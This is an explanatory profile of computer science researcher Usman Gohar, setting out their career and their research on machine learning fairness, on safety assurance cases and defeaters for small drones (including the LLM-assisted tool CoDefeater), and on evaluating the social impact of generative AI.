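# Usman Gohar: research on machine learning fairness, drone safety and the evaluation of generative AI

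## Who is Usman Gohar, and what path did they take into research?

Usman Gohar is a computer science researcher who began a doctorate at Iowa State University, in Ames, Iowa, in August 2020. Their research combines machine learning, in which programs learn to make predictions from data, with software engineering, the study of how to build reliable programs. In some papers, Gohar studies fairness in machine learning, particularly whether a model's decisions depend unfairly on a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as sex or race. Their dissertation project is about safety arguments for small drones. Gohar has also joined several large groups working on social impact evaluation, which assesses how generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) affects people and society rather than how well it performs tasks.

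Gohar is the sole first author of six of the ten papers listed on their 2025 CV, all six on fairness or drones. They share first authorship of a seventh, on fairness, with Prakhar Ganesh (both names have asterisks, the usual sign of equal contribution), and are second author to Michael Hunter on an eighth, on drones. The other two papers have long author lists. Irene Solaiman is first author of one, on the social impact of generative AI, and Bertie Vidgen is first author of the other, on a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared tests for AI. In computer science, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, so the fairness and drone papers are mostly Gohar's own projects, while the generative AI papers are group efforts to which they contributed.

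### Education and first jobs

Gohar earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering at the National University of Sciences and Technology in Pakistan, then a master's in computer science at the University of Minnesota Duluth. Their profile on the Iowa State website lists 2013 for the first degree and 2017 for the second, while their 2025 CV lists 2017 for the first and 2017 to 2019 for the second. The profile most likely gives starting years, which would make the two consistent. The CV's dates are supported by Gohar's work as a teaching assistant at Duluth from autumn 2017 to spring 2019, mostly in introductory computer science, with one term in natural language processing.

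In the summer of 2017, between the two degrees, Gohar interned at Progos Tech, a company in Islamabad, where they analysed shopping trends and worked on increasing a website's traffic from search engines. An earlier CV of Gohar's lists a summer research fellowship at the University of Minnesota in 2018 and an invited talk at Data Science Minneapolis in 2019 on "Trajectory Outlier Detection", which means finding unusual paths in movement data, such as a vehicle straying from its normal route.

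Gohar's *Selected Publications* goes back to a 2019 heading, before the doctorate began, and it is unclear which work belongs there. The talk may explain the heading, since a paper on trajectories would fit the date, but no source connects the two. The bibliographic database CSAuthors, in its entry *Usman Gohar*, lists at least ten papers between 2023 and 2025 and none earlier, so Gohar's traceable publication record starts with the fairness work.

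From September 2019 to August 2020, Gohar wrote software at Open Access Technology International in Minneapolis. They led a team of developers who built a forecasting system for microgrids, which are small local electricity networks. The main model predicted power demand from past demand, the weather and other outside factors, and Gohar says it improved accuracy by up to 10 per cent. Gohar also spent much of the job extracting data from live databases, cleaning it, evaluating the predictions, and automating releases so that fewer of them failed.

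This was practical engineering, and Gohar mentions no fairness or safety questions in connection with it. It does have something in common with their later research. In their 2025 CV, Gohar describes their interest as "the challenges that arise from operationalizing AI and data-driven software", meaning the problems that start when people put a model to use.

### The doctorate from 2020

Gohar started at Iowa State as a research assistant in August 2020 and also taught on a course in software development practices until spring 2023. Gohar seems to have taken some time to settle on a subject for the doctorate. The earlier CV lists projects on fairness and algorithmic bias alongside one on detecting events from tweets, for which Gohar grouped messages by their keywords. The first entry on Gohar's news page, from August 2020, is a travel grant for KDD, a data mining conference. The first entry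 related to fairness is from June 2021, when Gohar volunteered at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

Gohar interrupted their research for two industry internships. At Bayer, in the summer of 2021, they studied how irrigation affects predictions of crop yield, and gathered data on wells, rivers and aquifers from US government agencies. They also modeled how competitive Bayer's seeds were, using XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. XGBoost produces an ensemble, a model that combines the predictions of simpler models. Ensembles became the subject of Gohar's first fairness paper, though it is not known whether the internship influenced that choice.

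In their second internship, at the hard drive maker Seagate in the summer of 2023, Gohar used factory records and data from drives in the field to build a predictive model, which they say cut the existing error by 30 per cent. They also worked with Seagate's product and research teams on a change to the production process, which Gohar says raised the yield by 8 per cent.

In December 2022 the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), one of the field's leading conferences, accepted the paper on fairness in ensembles. The 2025 CV lists it under the 2022 conference, but Gohar's profile on the conference website, *Usman Gohar*, lists it in the 2023 programme, which fits the December acceptance. In April 2023 the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted a survey of intersectional fairness, meaning fairness towards groups defined by several protected attributes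 at once, such as older women. That year Iowa State's computer science department gave Gohar its Research Excellence Award for publishing at leading venues.

Gohar kept working on fairness when they turned to drones. In December 2023, ICSE accepted a paper, with Gohar as first author, on how to engineer fairness into the software that decides which drones may fly in low-altitude airspace. The paper applied a question from machine learning to a part of aviation where software was starting to make decisions about people. Papers focused purely on safety followed in 2024 and 2025, while Gohar continued to publish on fairness. The three strands of their research have therefore run side by side since 2023.

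### Supervisors and collaborators

Gohar wrote the ensemble paper with Sumon Biswas and Hridesh Rajan. Biswas studied fairness in machine learning pipelines as Rajan's doctoral student at Iowa State and defended their thesis in April 2022, some months before ICSE accepted the joint paper. Biswas then moved to Carnegie Mellon University as a postdoctoral researcher and is now an assistant professor at Case Western Reserve University. The co-authorship might suggest that Rajan supervised Gohar too.

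Iowa State University's *PhD Preliminary Oral Exam*, a notice for an exam on 12 December 2025, lists Robyn Lutz as Gohar's major professor, the university's term for a doctoral supervisor. The other committee members are Myra Cohen, Simanta Mitra, Samik Basu and Xiaoqiu Huang; Rajan is not on the committee. The project is titled "Defeater-Driven Framework for Software Safety Assurance in sUAS". A small uncrewed aircraft system (sUAS) is a small drone together with its controls, software and operator. A defeater is a fact or doubt that would weaken or invalidate part of an argument that a system is safe.

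So Lutz was Gohar's supervisor by December 2025. The public sources do not show how long Lutz had held the role, or whether Rajan or anyone else held it before. Co-writing a paper with a professor does not make that professor one's supervisor, so there may have been no change. Gohar was working with Lutz by December 2023, when ICSE accepted their co-authored paper on drone airspace.

Lutz and Cohen have been Gohar's most regular collaborators on drone research. They and Michael Hunter are in Iowa State's computer science department, and the three wrote *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* with Gohar (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property, and a safety case is an assurance case for safety. The four also wrote two papers from 2024, one on safety cases for drones in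 controlled airspace, with Hunter as first author, and one on using large language models to find defeaters.

Gohar's most frequent collaborator on fairness is Lu Cheng. Gohar and Cheng wrote the intersectional fairness survey as a pair. Cheng also co-authored a survey on long-term fairness, which is fairness judged over time as decisions change the people and data that later decisions depend on. Both also worked on a comparison of methods for reducing bias, which Gohar led jointly with Ganesh. Gohar is the only author these three papers share with the drone papers.

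The generative AI work came through a third, much larger group of collaborators around Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. Gohar is one of many co-authors of the paper on social impact that Solaiman led, which the 2025 CV lists as a forthcoming chapter in an Oxford handbook. This group overlaps with EvalEval ("evaluating evaluations"), a research coalition that Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI host.

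Gohar's role in the coalition is clearest from its author lists. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined what AI developers and outsiders report about the social effects of AI models. The paper has 35 authors: three leads, six "top contributors", twenty others, and six advisers, including Solaiman. As one of the top contributors, Gohar did a substantial share of the work but did not direct it.

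### Reviewing, organising and talks

Gohar's volunteer work has followed the same topics as their papers. They volunteered at FAccT in 2021 and 2023 and became its volunteer co-chair in 2024. They were also an ethics reviewer in 2023 and 2024 for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Ethics reviewers examine submissions that other reviewers have flagged for possible harm, such as data gathered without consent. In 2024 Gohar also reviewed ethics for the International Conference on Machine Learning and the Conference on Language Modeling, which focuses on systems like ChatGPT.

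Gohar has also stayed active in software engineering, serving in 2024 and 2025 on artifact evaluation committees, which check whether the code and data behind a published paper work as the paper claims. In 2025 they joined the programme committee of a workshop on datasets and evaluators for AI safety.

The most visible of these commitments was EvalEval's *Evaluating Evaluations*, an official NeurIPS workshop held on 15 December 2024 about how to measure the broader effects of generative AI. Gohar's CV lists them as an organiser and chair. That role and the following year's "top contributor" credit suggest they were more active in the coalition than being one of many authors would imply.

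Gohar's invited talks give a rough idea of which topics interested other people. In 2023 Gohar spoke at the University of Luxembourg about fairness in ensembles, and in 2024 at Princeton and Stanford about the social impact of generative AI. In 2025 they spoke to the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, about AI safety and fairness in drones. The FAA is the most relevant of these audiences to the dissertation, since regulators often require assurance cases before they accept a safety-critical system.

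### Status in 2026

Gohar's 2025 CV lists 2026 as the expected year of the doctorate. Doctoral students at Iowa State defend a research plan in a preliminary oral exam and the finished dissertation in a final one. The December 2025 notice announced Gohar's preliminary exam in advance, so it does not include the result.

The most recent dated record of Gohar is from June 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the EvalEval coalition on a common format for reporting AI test results, lists Gohar among more than forty authors, with an affiliation at Iowa State. This confirms their tie to the university but not their position there, so the exam notice is the latest document that shows them working towards the degree.

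No announcement of Gohar's final exam, completed degree or new post has surfaced. On 4 December 2026, the events page of Iowa State University's computer science department listed two doctoral final exams for later that month, both for other students. The page lists only future events, so it would not have shown an exam held earlier in 2026. Gohar may have graduated on schedule or may still be writing the dissertation.

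## What did Gohar's research on fairness in machine learning find?

Gohar's fairness research is mostly about models that sort people, for example by predicting who will repay a loan. Researchers check such a model for fairness by comparing groups that differ in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. Group fairness requires the model's decisions or errors to be similar across groups. In two sets of experiments and two surveys, Gohar and their co-authors found that a fairness score depends heavily on how developers build the model, which groups they compare and when they measure fairness.

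One common measure is the statistical parity difference, which is the favourable-outcome rate of the disadvantaged group minus that of the advantaged group. If a bank approves 30% of women and 50% of men, the difference is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. A score of zero means both groups get loans at the same rate, which researchers call demographic parity. This measure doesn't take into account whether applicants would repay. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay, so a model can pass one test and fail the other.

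Bias mitigation is an attempt to reduce a model's unfairness by changing its data, training or outputs. Researchers call these three options pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

### Fairness in ensembles

Most early fairness research looked at single models. Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, looked at ensembles instead. They covered four ways of combining simpler models into one:

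- Bagging trains many models separately, usually on random samples of the data, and averages their predictions. A random forest does this with decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions.
- Boosting trains models in sequence, with each one correcting the errors of those before it. XGBoost and AdaBoost are examples.
- Voting lets different kinds of model vote on the answer.
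- Stacking trains a further model, the meta-learner, to decide how much weight each prediction gets.

The team took popular models from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share code and compete. They used four datasets to predict who earns over $50,000, who survived the Titanic, who will open a bank deposit and who is a credit risk. The protected attribute was age in the bank deposit dataset and sex in the other three. They ran each experiment ten times and scored the models on accuracy and five fairness measures.

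The paper reports 168 models, which equals six models of each of seven types on each of four datasets, but its table of collected models adds up to 121. Kaggle had too few models of some types, so the team added default models from a software library, which may explain some of the difference.

Ensembles inherited unfairness from their component models, but models that were fair on their own could also make an ensemble less fair. One voting ensemble of nine models had a statistical parity difference of −0.203, to the disadvantage of women. Removing two models that were fair when tested alone improved it to −0.148. A developer therefore cannot assume that combining fair models will produce a fair ensemble.

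The depth of the decision trees also affected fairness. In the Titanic data, sex is the most informative feature, so the trees split on it first. A shallow tree can use few other features, so sex dominates the prediction. XGBoost, whose trees are six levels deep by default, had the best overall balance of accuracy and fairness. AdaBoost, with one-level trees, had the worst average fairness rank on all four datasets. When Gohar and colleagues compared the two learning methods using six-level trees, AdaBoost's method was fairer on three datasets, with no significant difference on the fourth. AdaBoost's poor ranking therefore seems to come from its shallow trees.

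The fairness of voting ensembles depended on how they counted the votes. One ensemble for predicting income included a decision tree that always gave a probability of 0 or 1, while the other models gave values in between. When the ensemble averaged the probabilities, the tree had an outsized influence and the statistical parity difference was −0.14. Giving each model one equal vote brought the difference closer to zero, at −0.07, but accuracy fell from 83% to 81%. In some other ensembles, averaging was fairer.

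Adding a second layer of models to stacking ensembles produced the largest general improvement. The statistical parity difference improved by 31.8%, while accuracy fell by 6.5%. The paper describes this loss as minor, though it might matter in uses such as lending. Adding randomness was less useful. Trees that chose their split points at random were less fair on three datasets, and randomly leaving out earlier trees during boosting helped on the income data but hurt on the Titanic data.

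The advice is to measure the fairness of each component as well as the ensemble, try different tree depths and voting methods, and repeat the training several times. Repetition matters because fairness scores varied more between runs than accuracy did, especially on the small datasets. At the time, the standard software libraries had no tools for checking the fairness of the components.

The paper concludes that developers can make ensembles fairer without bias mitigation. The results support that, but the improved voting ensemble still left women almost 15 percentage points behind men.

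Later work has looked at when an ensemble is certain to be fair. In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) list Gohar's study among earlier work that proposed no fairness intervention of its own. In their method, each model in the ensemble must meet a fairness requirement before the models vote. They proved that the ensemble will detect at least a set share of the true cases of a disease in each group if every model does so and the ensemble is more often confidently right than confidently wrong about those cases. The second condition holds if the models make independent errors and the minimum share is above 50%.

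Equal results across groups are harder to guarantee, because voting can help one group more than another. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) documents this across 15 image recognition tasks. Adjusting the outputs after training removed much of the added unfairness and kept the gain in performance. Gohar's warning about combining fair parts still holds in general, but fairness is now known to carry over under certain conditions.

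### Intersectional fairness

The ensemble study used one protected attribute per dataset. Newer methods can handle several. For example, *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) describes tree ensembles that developers can tune for fairness on both sex and race. But a model can be fair on each attribute separately and still be unfair to people with certain combinations of them.

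Suppose that a bank's applicants fall into four subgroups of equal size, with these approval rates:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Younger | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The statistical parity difference is zero for sex and zero for age, yet the subgroups that combine sex and age differ by 20 percentage points. Intersectional fairness is fairness towards such subgroups. The idea comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued in 1989 that Black women face different discrimination from women or Black people in general.

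Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, produced what they describe as the first classification of the field's definitions and methods. They sorted the definitions into six families:

| Definition | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness | Each subgroup's gap from the overall rate, multiplied by its share of the population, stays below a limit | Small subgroups count for little |
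| Calibration-based | Predicted probabilities match real frequencies in every subgroup | Heavy computation when there are many subgroups |
| Metric-based | Similar people get similar predictions | Someone has to define "similar" |
| Differential fairness | Outcome rates for any two subgroups have a ratio close to 1 | Rates are unreliable in small subgroups |
| Max-min fairness | The worst-off subgroup does as well as possible | Rates are unreliable in small subgroups |
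| Probabilistic fairness | Only a small share of people face unfairness above a limit | Some subgroups may go unprotected |

The choice of definition matters most for small subgroups. In the example above, younger women have an approval rate 10 points below the overall rate and make up a quarter of the applicants, so their subgroup fairness score is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. If the gap were the same but they made up 1% of applicants, the score would be 0.001, and a model could pass the test while treating them just as badly.

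*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) introduced differential fairness, which requires the ratio between any two subgroups' rates to lie between e^−ε and e^ε, regardless of the subgroups' sizes. A smaller ε is stricter. Here the ratio is 60/40 = 1.5, so the model satisfies the definition only if ε is at least 0.41.

Fairness definitions that count every subgroup equally run into sparse data, because the number of subgroups multiplies with each attribute. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 combinations, many of which would contain very few people. A measured gap of 20 percentage points between two subgroups of 20 people each could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about 30 points, compared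 with about 3 points for subgroups of 2,000.

Some mitigation methods use data on people's protected attributes. In one approach, an auditing program searches for the subgroup that the model treats worst, a learning program adjusts the model, and the two steps repeat. Other methods do without such data, which privacy law may restrict, and train the model to reduce its worst errors on any sufficiently large set of people. Gohar and Cheng warn that this can fit the model to a few unusual records. A related method, which looks for regions of the data with many errors, can miss a subgroup whose members do not stand out in their other attributes.

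Their main criticism is that many researchers protect only the subgroups that are easy to measure. This can repeat the original problem, because a model may look fair for those subgroups while treating others badly. They recommend involving affected people in choosing the subgroups and collecting more representative data. They also point out that equal rates do not solve every problem. For example, equal hiring rates would not fix the shortage of Black women in technology jobs.

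Later research has confirmed that sparse data is the central problem but has not settled how to handle it. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) proposes protecting only the large subgroups and each single-attribute group. This makes the statistics manageable, but it is the compromise that Gohar and Cheng criticised. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that researchers who ignore the margin of error can mistake random variation for bias or overlook small but real gaps in large groups.

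*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) adds that the problem affects mitigation as well as measurement. If a method penalises every gap in the training data, the model can learn to correct random noise instead of real bias. The paper proposes giving more weight to statistically significant gaps. The benefit depends on how many subgroups have gaps clear enough to pass the significance test, so the smallest subgroups may still gain little.

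### Long-term fairness

The definitions so far measure a model's fairness at a single moment. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on fairness over time in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*. Gohar's 2025 CV lists this survey as under review.

A lending rule that is fair today can widen the gap between groups later. Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, so the statistical parity difference is zero. Group A is wealthier, and 45 of its 50 borrowers repay. In group B, 30 repay and 20 default. Repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 10 points, and defaulting lowers it by 20.

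- Group A's average score rises by (45 × 10 − 5 × 20) / 100 = 3.5 points.
- Group B's average score changes by (30 × 10 − 20 × 20) / 100 = −1 point.

The gap has grown by 4.5 points, and the equal approval rate, which was meant to help group B, has left its applicants with worse scores for the next round. If the bank had approved only the 25 safest applicants in group B, and 22 of them had repaid, the group's average would have risen by 1.6 points.

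These numbers are invented, but the mechanism comes from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues that the survey discusses. They found that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the circumstances. A fairness rule can even cause harm in cases where lending without one would not.

The survey also covers feedback loops in the data itself. If police patrol one area more heavily, they record more crime there, and a model trained on those records leads to still more patrols in that area.

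Researchers have proposed several definitions of long-term fairness. Some compare the effort that rejected people in each group would need to make to get a better decision. Others combine each group's outcomes over time, which can mislead if demand changes. Suppose a bank approves 10 of 100 qualified applicants from one group in the first year and 9 of 10 in the second. The yearly rates of 10% and 90% average 50%, but the bank has approved only 19 of 110 applicants, or 17%. The yearly average would make this group look as well treated as one with a 50% approval rate in both years. One newer definition avoids this by dividing total approvals by total qualified applicants.

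Gohar and colleagues point out that most studies consider only one protected attribute at a time, that many of the learning methods need more data than real lenders or employers could supply, and that researchers know little about how short-term fairness conflicts with long-term fairness.

Work from 2026 supports the survey's main point, mostly through simulations. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* simulates a lender whose applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10, and finds that rules based on fairness at one moment fail to produce fairness over time. *Simulating Eutopia* adds that people respond to past decisions, so a group may apply more or less often depending on how the lender has treated it. The paper also explains that researchers rely on simulation because a real test would mean using lending rules they expect to harm people, which is unethical and conflicts with fair-lending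 regulation. Simulations can show that a fairness rule might backfire, but not how often real rules do. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* reviews research on hiring, lending and education and concludes, much like the survey, that fairness rules can help, harm or make no difference.

### Comparing bias mitigation methods

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2024) asked whether it makes sense to rank bias mitigation methods from best to worst. A method called HSIC, which penalises a model for making predictions that are statistically related to the protected attribute, had ranked best overall in an earlier benchmark. That benchmark used the same training settings for every method, and those settings may suit one method better than another.

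The team reused the benchmark's code, with seven in-processing methods and seven tabular datasets. For each dataset, they tried seven combinations of model size, learning rate (how far the model adjusts at each step) and batch size (how many records it processes at once). They also varied the strength of each method and the random starting point of training.

The ranking of the methods changed with the settings. On the income dataset, HSIC did best under the original benchmark's settings, but two other methods matched or beat it under other settings. With very large batches and a high learning rate, most of the previously strong methods failed to train properly, and two that had been unremarkable gave good fairness scores. HSIC was also not a clear winner on the two smallest datasets. It compares pairs of records within a batch, so the small batches used for those datasets probably put it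 at a disadvantage.

When the team compared only the best results from each method, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on the German credit data. The team concluded that most methods can perform about equally well if developers tune them, so one method may look best because of the test settings.

Developers can then choose a method by other criteria, such as training time. On a large census dataset, training took 6 minutes 45 seconds with no mitigation, 6 minutes 50 seconds with a simple method called DiffDP, and about 10 minutes with HSIC. Developers can also consider how arbitrary the decisions are, which the team measured as the share of people whose prediction changed between models of similar accuracy. On the income data, this share was 17% without mitigation, 30% with DiffDP and 47% with a method called AdvDebias. A method can therefore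 improve fairness between groups while making each person's outcome depend more on chance.

The experiments covered only in-processing methods and settings used during training, and the team did not look for patterns that would help developers choose settings. Comparing methods by their best results also favours developers who can afford many training runs. The team acknowledges that where retraining is too expensive, a method with consistent results may be a better choice than one with a better top result.

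In later work, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have proposed hundreds of mitigation methods, and that a method that works in one context may not suit another. They propose a standard information sheet to document how each method works. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tested two post-processing methods and found that each did better in different cases, which suggests that the problem is not limited to in-processing. It also found no settings that were fair everywhere.

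*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tuned the settings of image models separately for every method and dataset. This took more than 10,000 hours on graphics processors, which shows how much computing a fair comparison can require. The study found that some training choices, including the algorithm that updates the model, consistently affect the balance between fairness and performance. That gives developers an idea of what to tune first.

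## What is Gohar's doctoral project on drone safety?

Gohar's doctoral project is about finding weak points in arguments that a small drone is safe to fly. The abstract that Iowa State University published for the December 2025 exam divides the work into three parts. Gohar first studies what a drone needs to operate safely and what can go wrong, then classifies the defeaters that can undermine a safety argument, and finally uses automation to help people find them.

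Engineers have mostly used assurance cases for systems that change little and behave predictably. Drones fly with different pilots, in different places and weather, so an assumption that holds on one flight can fail on the next.

The abstract doesn't name any papers. The second part clearly matches a 2025 classification of defeaters, and the third matches a 2024 system called CoDefeater. The first part probably draws on a survey about access to airspace, and perhaps on work led by Michael Hunter on a reusable safety case.

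### How an assurance case works

Suppose a team wants to show that a drone can cope with the day's wind. The argument might go like this:

- Claim: the drone can fly safely in today's wind.
- Evidence: the manufacturer tested it in winds of up to 10 metres per second (m/s), and a weather station on the ground reports gusts of 6 m/s.
- Reasoning: today's wind is within the tested range.
- Defeater: unless the wind is above 10 m/s at the height where the drone will fly.

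The defeater shows that the evidence is not enough to support the claim, because nobody has measured the wind at the right height. It does not prove that the drone will crash. The team could test the drone in stronger winds, keep the flight low or add a wind sensor. Each answer may have defeaters of its own. For example, a sensor can be faulty. In a full assurance case, a claim about the whole flight rests on many smaller claims like this one, such as claims about the battery, the radio link and the pilot.

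Engineers have methods for tracing the causes of an accident and the consequences of a broken part. Defeaters concern the argument itself, which can be wrong even when every part works. A weak argument can also make people overconfident, and Gohar's papers cite the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 as an example.

### Who should be allowed to fly?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing a traffic management system for low-altitude drones, with research support from NASA. Software may eventually approve or refuse most flights, because there will be too many requests for people to review. For *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations* (2024), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues surveyed people about what such software should consider.

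The existing US system gives permission to fly without considering the drone's condition or the pilot's record. The paper describes a six-rotor drone that suffered interference, climbed suddenly and almost crashed. The drone's team grounded it for repairs, but a few days later another pilot flew it unrepaired, and it crashed. Software with access to the drone's history could have refused the second flight.

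The team described each flight request by four factors: the pilot, the drone, the conditions and the mission. Each factor had three levels, such as novice, average and experienced for the pilot. That makes 81 combinations, from which the team chose nine. Each participant saw five of the nine, selected at random, decided whether to approve each flight and rated how much each factor mattered. They then rated 13 more specific considerations from 0 to 100.

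The team recruited people at an airport event, through a network of emergency responders who use drones, and online. They received 96 responses and kept 46 after removing those that were incomplete or gave the same answer throughout. Most participants flew drones. Only nine described themselves as concerned community members, and two as city planners.

Participants gave the most weight to the weather and the nature of the mission, and less to the history of the pilot and drone. They cared more about whether a pilot had flown in similar conditions than about past crashes. Certified pilots gave more weight to the mission than other participants did, and less to the pilot's experience.

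Participants were divided on some of the flights. In one, a novice wanted to inspect a building in good conditions but had once flown a different drone into a house. Eleven people approved the flight, 13 refused and two were unsure. Five of the 16 certified pilots approved it, compared with six of the ten other participants, but with so few people that difference could be chance. Certified pilots also approved fewer flights overall, which the team suggests may come from their safety training.

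Many participants wanted a person to supervise the software, and some rejected AI altogether. One wrote, "Don't use AI for this." Others thought the current rules are already too strict because most drones pose little risk. Some also worried that commercial traffic and expensive equipment requirements could push hobbyists out of the airspace. The team planned to explore having people review appeals and difficult cases, and suggested that the software could approve some flights with restrictions instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

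Fairness in this study is mostly about who gets access to the airspace and who has a say in the rules. Unlike Gohar's machine learning papers, the study did not compare approval rates across a protected attribute. There were no past decisions to examine, and the team saw this as an opportunity to consider fairness before anyone trained a system on biased records. The survey was small and drew mainly on drone users, so it can't establish what the wider public would accept.

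Gohar's CV gives only the title of their 2025 talk to the FAA on drone safety and fairness. But the survey was about the system the FAA is developing, so its findings would have been directly relevant.

### One safety case for many drones

Approving flights automatically would require a safety case for each one, and hobbyists rarely have the expertise to write their own. In *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces*, first presented in 2024, Hunter, Gohar and colleagues (2025) proposed a template that software could fill in. They borrowed the idea from software product lines, in which companies build many versions of a program from shared parts.

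The team first listed the features that can vary between flights, such as the pilot's experience, the type of drone and the weather. Their partial list has 51 features, which allow 288,202 valid combinations. They then wrote a general safety case with blanks for details such as the drone's wind limit. For each request, software would fill in the blanks from weather services, manufacturers' specifications and the pilot's flight plan, and check whether the evidence supports every claim.

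The paper works through two flights:

| | DJI Mini 4 Pro, about $1,000 | DEERC D20, about $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gusts | 6 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Wind limit | 10 m/s, from the manufacturer | 3 m/s, a default value |
| Planned flight time | 16 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Battery life | 34 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Result | Pass | Fail, because of the wind |

The weather differed between the two flights, but swapping the conditions would not change either result on wind. The D20 fails because its manual warns against flying in wind but gives no limit, so the team assumed a low one. This assumption is cautious, but it would also lead to more refusals for people with cheap or home-built drones that lack good documentation. The hobbyists' concerns about access therefore apply to technical choices like default values as well as to the rules.

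Hunter and colleagues do not settle what should happen after a failed check. A closed-access system would refuse the flight, while an open-access system would admit any certified or trusted pilot and offer the safety case as a checklist. They say US regulations generally favour open access. Their design gives certified pilots with enough flying hours a separate, simpler safety case and applies the weather check to everyone else.

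The paper demonstrates the idea on only the pilot and weather parts of a safety case, and the team had not yet finished a tool to automate it. In 2025, Hunter, Gohar and others published a follow-up on SafeCert, a step towards generating such cases automatically.

### Classifying defeaters

The template can only check the claims its designers thought to include. The Mini 4 Pro passes the wind check because 6 is less than 10, but the manufacturer's limit might not apply in turbulence or to an ageing drone. Gohar and colleagues classified defeaters from published safety cases in their 2025 taxonomy to help people look for such problems systematically.

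They searched papers from 2004 to 2024, but few included both a safety argument and its defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on drones. Two of the authors analysed the defeaters independently, then agreed on seven categories:

| Category | What is wrong | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The reasoning is faulty | The battery has never had a fault, so it must be healthy |
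| Contextual | Real conditions differ from those assumed | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected |
| Evidence validity | The evidence is unreliable or incomplete | Tests of the wind limit left out turbulence |
| Requirements | A safety requirement is missing, wrong or unclear | The stated radio range may not allow for trees and buildings |
| Structural | The design has a weakness | The transmitter has no backup |
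| Adversarial | Someone causes harm deliberately | An attacker jams the radio link |
| Uncertainty | Something is random or unknown | Random turbulence stops the drone avoiding an obstacle |

Wind problems appear in several categories, and the category affects what a team should do. If the tests left out turbulence, the team can run more tests. If the turbulence is random, more data will not remove the randomness, so the team needs a larger safety margin. The logical category includes false precision, such as approving a flight because the forecast gusts are 17.9 m/s and the limit is 18 m/s.

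Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that a checklist may discourage people from looking for new kinds of problem. Six arguments are also a small basis for a general classification. The team tried the classification on their own safety case for drone flights but left tests with other users for later.

### Using language models to find defeaters

Finding defeaters takes time and imagination, and people tend to overlook flaws in arguments they already believe. Gohar, Hunter, Robyn Lutz and Myra Cohen designed CoDefeater to help. It prompts a large language model, a program that generates text, to suggest how each claim it is given from an assurance case could fail. Safety analysts then decide which suggestions are worth pursuing. Gohar published it in 2024 in a conference track for new ideas, so it was early-stage work.

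The team tested CoDefeater on two systems and found that it could suggest both known defeaters and realistic new ones. One of the assurance cases, for a drone battery, included the claim that the battery had enough charge for the flight. A defeater for that claim was "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated."

The other system appears to have been CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, describe a test that fits CoDefeater, although they don't name it. A research group asked a model to find defeaters for 58 statements about the collider, and people rated how well the answers matched the known defeaters. The model fully identified more than half. The rest were partial matches or misses, so an analyst relying on the model alone would have overlooked some known problems.

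That result is now mainly of historical interest, because language models have improved a great deal since 2024. But the criticisms of the test method by NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman still apply. The examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating answers it had already seen. They were also small academic examples, while a real aircraft safety case includes much more. The two researchers found no evidence that the models' ability would extend to full safety arguments.

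The first objection applies less to new defeaters, since they are not in the published answers. But someone still has to judge whether they matter, and Graydon and Lehman point out that nobody knows how well people supervise this kind of output. They suggest comparing the models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of defeaters. Gohar's taxonomy could serve as the checklist, but the group has not published that comparison.

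*LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested language models on the related task of reviewing whole assurance cases and concluded that they could not yet replace human reviewers. CoDefeater was always meant to keep a person involved, but it is still unknown how much time it saves that person or how many additional serious problems it helps them find.

### Keeping a record of defeaters

In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) proposed a standard form for documenting defeaters, so that teams have a record of why each one mattered and how they dealt with it. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for good documentation, such as recording who found the defeater, what they assumed and what risk remains. The form groups the criteria under what, why, who, when, where and how. It borrows from model cards and data cards, which AI developers use to document their models and datasets.

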